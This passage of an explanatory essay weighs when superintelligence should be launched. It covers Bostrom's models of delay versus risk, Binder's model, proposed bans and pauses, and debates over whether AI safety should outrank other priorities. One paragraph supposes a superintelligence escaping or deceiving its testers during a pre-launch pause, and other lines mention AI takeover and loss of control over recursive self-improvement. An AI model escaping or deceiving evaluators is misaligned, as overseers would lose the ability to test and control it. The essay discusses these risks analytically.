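The same discussion gives a reason to think the state risks are higher. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations spreading through space, so something, called the Great Filter, must usually prevent them from arising or spreading. A superintelligence that killed its makers is a poor candidate, because it could itself spread through space. If the Filter lies ahead of humanity, it is therefore more likely to be some other danger. But the Filter may lie in the past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, in which case the absence of aliens is no evidence about humanity's future.

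*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra safety work raises the chance of surviving the transition by more than the state risk lowers the chance of reaching it. Suppose the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the step risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work cuts the step risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk and adds about a tenth of a point. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about 29 years, when the step risk has fallen below 1 per cent. If the state risk were 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be only eight years.

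### Ten years against one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for extreme haste. Bostrom estimates that the local supercluster contains ten trillion stars and supposes that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. The loss would be far greater if computers could run human minds.

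But Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use his title phrase, "astronomical waste", to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term.

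The figure of 10 million years is easy to reproduce. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, then 10 million years is 1 per cent of its future, so losing that time is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing the whole future. A ten-year delay loses about one part in 100 million of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point.

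The answer changes if only people now alive count. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone and that success gives each survivor 1,400 more years. The average person can then expect 1,120 more years. If the launch comes ten years later at the same risk, about 620 million people, nearly 8 per cent of the world's population, will die before then at the current death rate. The rest will live through those ten years and then face the same odds. The average falls by about 80 years, to about 1,040.

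| Whose lives count | Cost of a ten-year delay | Value of a one-point fall in risk | Fall in risk that makes the delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years | One part in 100 million of the future | One part in 100 | About a millionth of a point |
| People now alive | 80 years each | 14 years each | About 6 points |

Both calculations favour some delay if the danger is high and safety research is making good progress, but the amount of progress required differs between them by a factor of millions. The billion-year calculation also assumes that creating additional happy people is as valuable as saving people who already exist, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Many people reject one or both assumptions. Even someone who accepts them has a reason to delay only if the delay makes the transition safer, since it otherwise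 just adds state risk.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who count only existing lives should give more weight to speed, so his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is less of a reversal than it may seem. In the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the timing for all future people too, but left that for later work "which might never get done".

### The best date for people now alive

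Most of the 2026 paper is about how long to wait. The heart patient might do better with a more skilful surgeon next year, provided that she lives that long. In Bostrom's basic model, people have a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk of catastrophe is p today and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

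t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If this is negative, people should launch at once. Otherwise, the formula implies that they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). They should launch when the risk is about 3 per cent if safety work removes half of it each year, 19 per cent if it removes a tenth, and 69 per cent if it removes a hundredth. The acceptable risk is higher when progress is slower because too many people would die while waiting for small improvements.

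The table compares Bostrom's answer with the wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival if the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year. In both columns, safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | None | 16 years |
| 20 per cent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 per cent | 9 years | 38 years |
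| 80 per cent | 14 years | 42 years |

The middle column overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths among people now alive will come decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies. With the actual death rate, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 6 or 7 per cent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, they should wait about ten years instead of eight months.

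The results also depend on how much people value distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to someone today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. In his calculations, a typical degree of caution makes the best delays longer, but usually not by much.

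Medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer more. Bostrom grants that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. He considers such a medical breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Weaker AI systems might contribute to the breakthrough, which would give people much of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk of building it.

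The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may never benefit from a launch in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to those who are worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. But unlike a patient deciding about her own operation, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody. An earlier launch might raise average life expectancy while imposing a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it.

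In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, calls the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

### When a pause would help most

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should quickly reach the ability to build superintelligent AI and then perhaps pause before putting it into full use. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems that may differ from it. Once they have the actual system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and eventually diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

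Anthropic's automated safety researchers reduced known faults within days, which is some evidence for this burst of progress, but a pause might do little about dangers that nobody had thought to measure. Bostrom also assumes that the system is harmless while people study it. A superintelligence that could escape or deceive its testers might cause a catastrophe before anyone decided to launch it. If so, the dangerous step comes earlier than in his model, and the pause would have to come earlier too.

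The effects of a pause also depend on who pauses. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead for extra safety work without any new law, but Bostrom observes that such leads are only a few months long. A government could order a longer pause, though if it exempted military projects, development might move there. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but it would require inspections and strong enforcement. Bostrom worries that the ban might become permanent or lead to a totalitarian authority.

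He lists several ways even a temporary pause could do harm. If it came too early and people saw no benefit, they might refuse a later pause that they needed more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI ability could jump suddenly when it ended. These dangers depend heavily on the details of the pause. For instance, a pause that also restricted the supply of chips would limit the potential jump but be harder to enforce.

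### Calls to stop and the replies to them

In October 2025, hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Tech Titans and Top Execs Unite to Halt the Race Toward AI* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Bostrom's model does not include public support, since it covers how long people would live but not whether they had accepted the risk.

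Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They set no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Given their beliefs, that delay is consistent with his model. Under the model, if launching superintelligence today meant almost certain death and safety research was progressing slowly, people should wait for decades even if only those now alive counted.

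In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In support of a ban, Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

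Hinton's estimate alone does not settle the matter. If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic model would be immediately for an initial risk of 10 per cent and after eight months for 20 per cent. Under Binder's rule, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait would be 22 to 29 years. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban because they care about different things.

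In November 2026, Alexandr Wang of Meta reacted to the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by warning that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the future. Business Today reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains in question. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" and not to hand society over to AI.

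In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not promise Meta would slow down. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China. The people who run AI companies can all issue warnings and sincerely want to slow down, but still keep racing if each company will slow down only when the others do.

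Opponents of a slowdown often argue that the United States must not let China build superintelligence first. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, because a lead of a few months would soon be gone. It is weaker against a joint pause. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supports a joint pause, arguing that China is also worried about the risk. Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. His model can't show whether either country would trust the inspections.

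Others reject a slowdown because of the benefits they expect, including cures for disease, solutions to climate change and an end to scarcity. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein disagrees with both sides because she doesn't believe superintelligence is coming. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software. Someone who shares her view could still support tighter rules on AI, but out of concern about surveillance and automated warfare rather than superintelligence.

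### Whether one problem outranks the rest

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count all future people should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". If they also believe that superintelligence is the greatest such risk, making it safe seems more important than almost anything else. Some people also expect a safe superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, which is another reason to concentrate on safety.

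MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that last idea. They agree that AI could take over, but they expect rapid technological progress to create many other problems, some of which will arise before a trustworthy superintelligence exists to help. New techniques could make deadly pathogens cheaper to produce. A country might build armed drones so small that one for each person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. A small group might seize power with an automated army. People would also have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether digital beings have rights.

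If the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. AI advisers could help people think faster, but they could not easily speed up elections, treaties or public debate.

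Some solutions also become harder to reach once people know who has built superintelligence first. Suppose two countries are equally likely to do so. Both might agree beforehand to share the benefits, because either could lose. Once one had succeeded, it would have much less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work on power-sharing agreements and slow-moving institutions to begin before the intelligence explosion. They also recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and building AI tools that help groups make decisions.

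A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the paper assumes people can control superintelligence, which nobody has shown. If they can't, plans for sharing its benefits will be useless. But measures against engineered diseases or an automated coup could help before superintelligence arrives, and might be worthwhile even if it never does.

Thorstad doubts that the idea of an intelligence explosion should influence priorities so much. He writes that it contributed to a change in giving within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good. Donors moved money from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe, including from self-improving AI. Since he thinks the hypothesis lacks good evidence, he sees less urgency in that work and in plans to redistribute the enormous profits that AI companies might earn after an explosion.

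He adds that if the danger is distant, research done today may not apply to the systems that eventually cause it. Safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades would help little with modern neural networks. Future generations will also know more and have more money, and may have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

How much Thorstad's doubt should matter to a donor again depends on whose lives the donor counts. Suppose $10 million could either save 2,000 lives through global health or fund safety work that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million if an intelligence explosion is coming. If the donor counts only the eight billion people alive today, safety work saves 8,000 lives on average if an explosion is certain, but only 800 if its probability is 10 per cent, which makes global health the better choice. If the donor also counts the 10^23 people who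 could live in the supercluster at one time, safety work is better even if the probability of an explosion is one in a billion.

If no realistic amount of evidence could change a result, that is a reason to distrust the method. Nobody knows whether the project would reduce the risk at all, let alone by one in a million. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may sometimes increase existential risk, because selfish developers who want to survive could become willing to launch systems they would otherwise consider too dangerous. If the project might raise the risk instead of lowering it, multiplying its effect by a vast number of future people increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

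Thorstad's argument for leaving the problem to later generations has become weaker since he published it in 2024. METR found that AI has already helped to speed up research at Anthropic. This makes it less likely that the important systems are so distant or so different that nobody can usefully prepare for them, though it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow. Many of the problems MacAskill and Moorhouse list, such as concentrated power and engineered diseases, could be serious even if AI improved steadily, so a donor could work on them without taking a position on how fast AI will speed up its own development.
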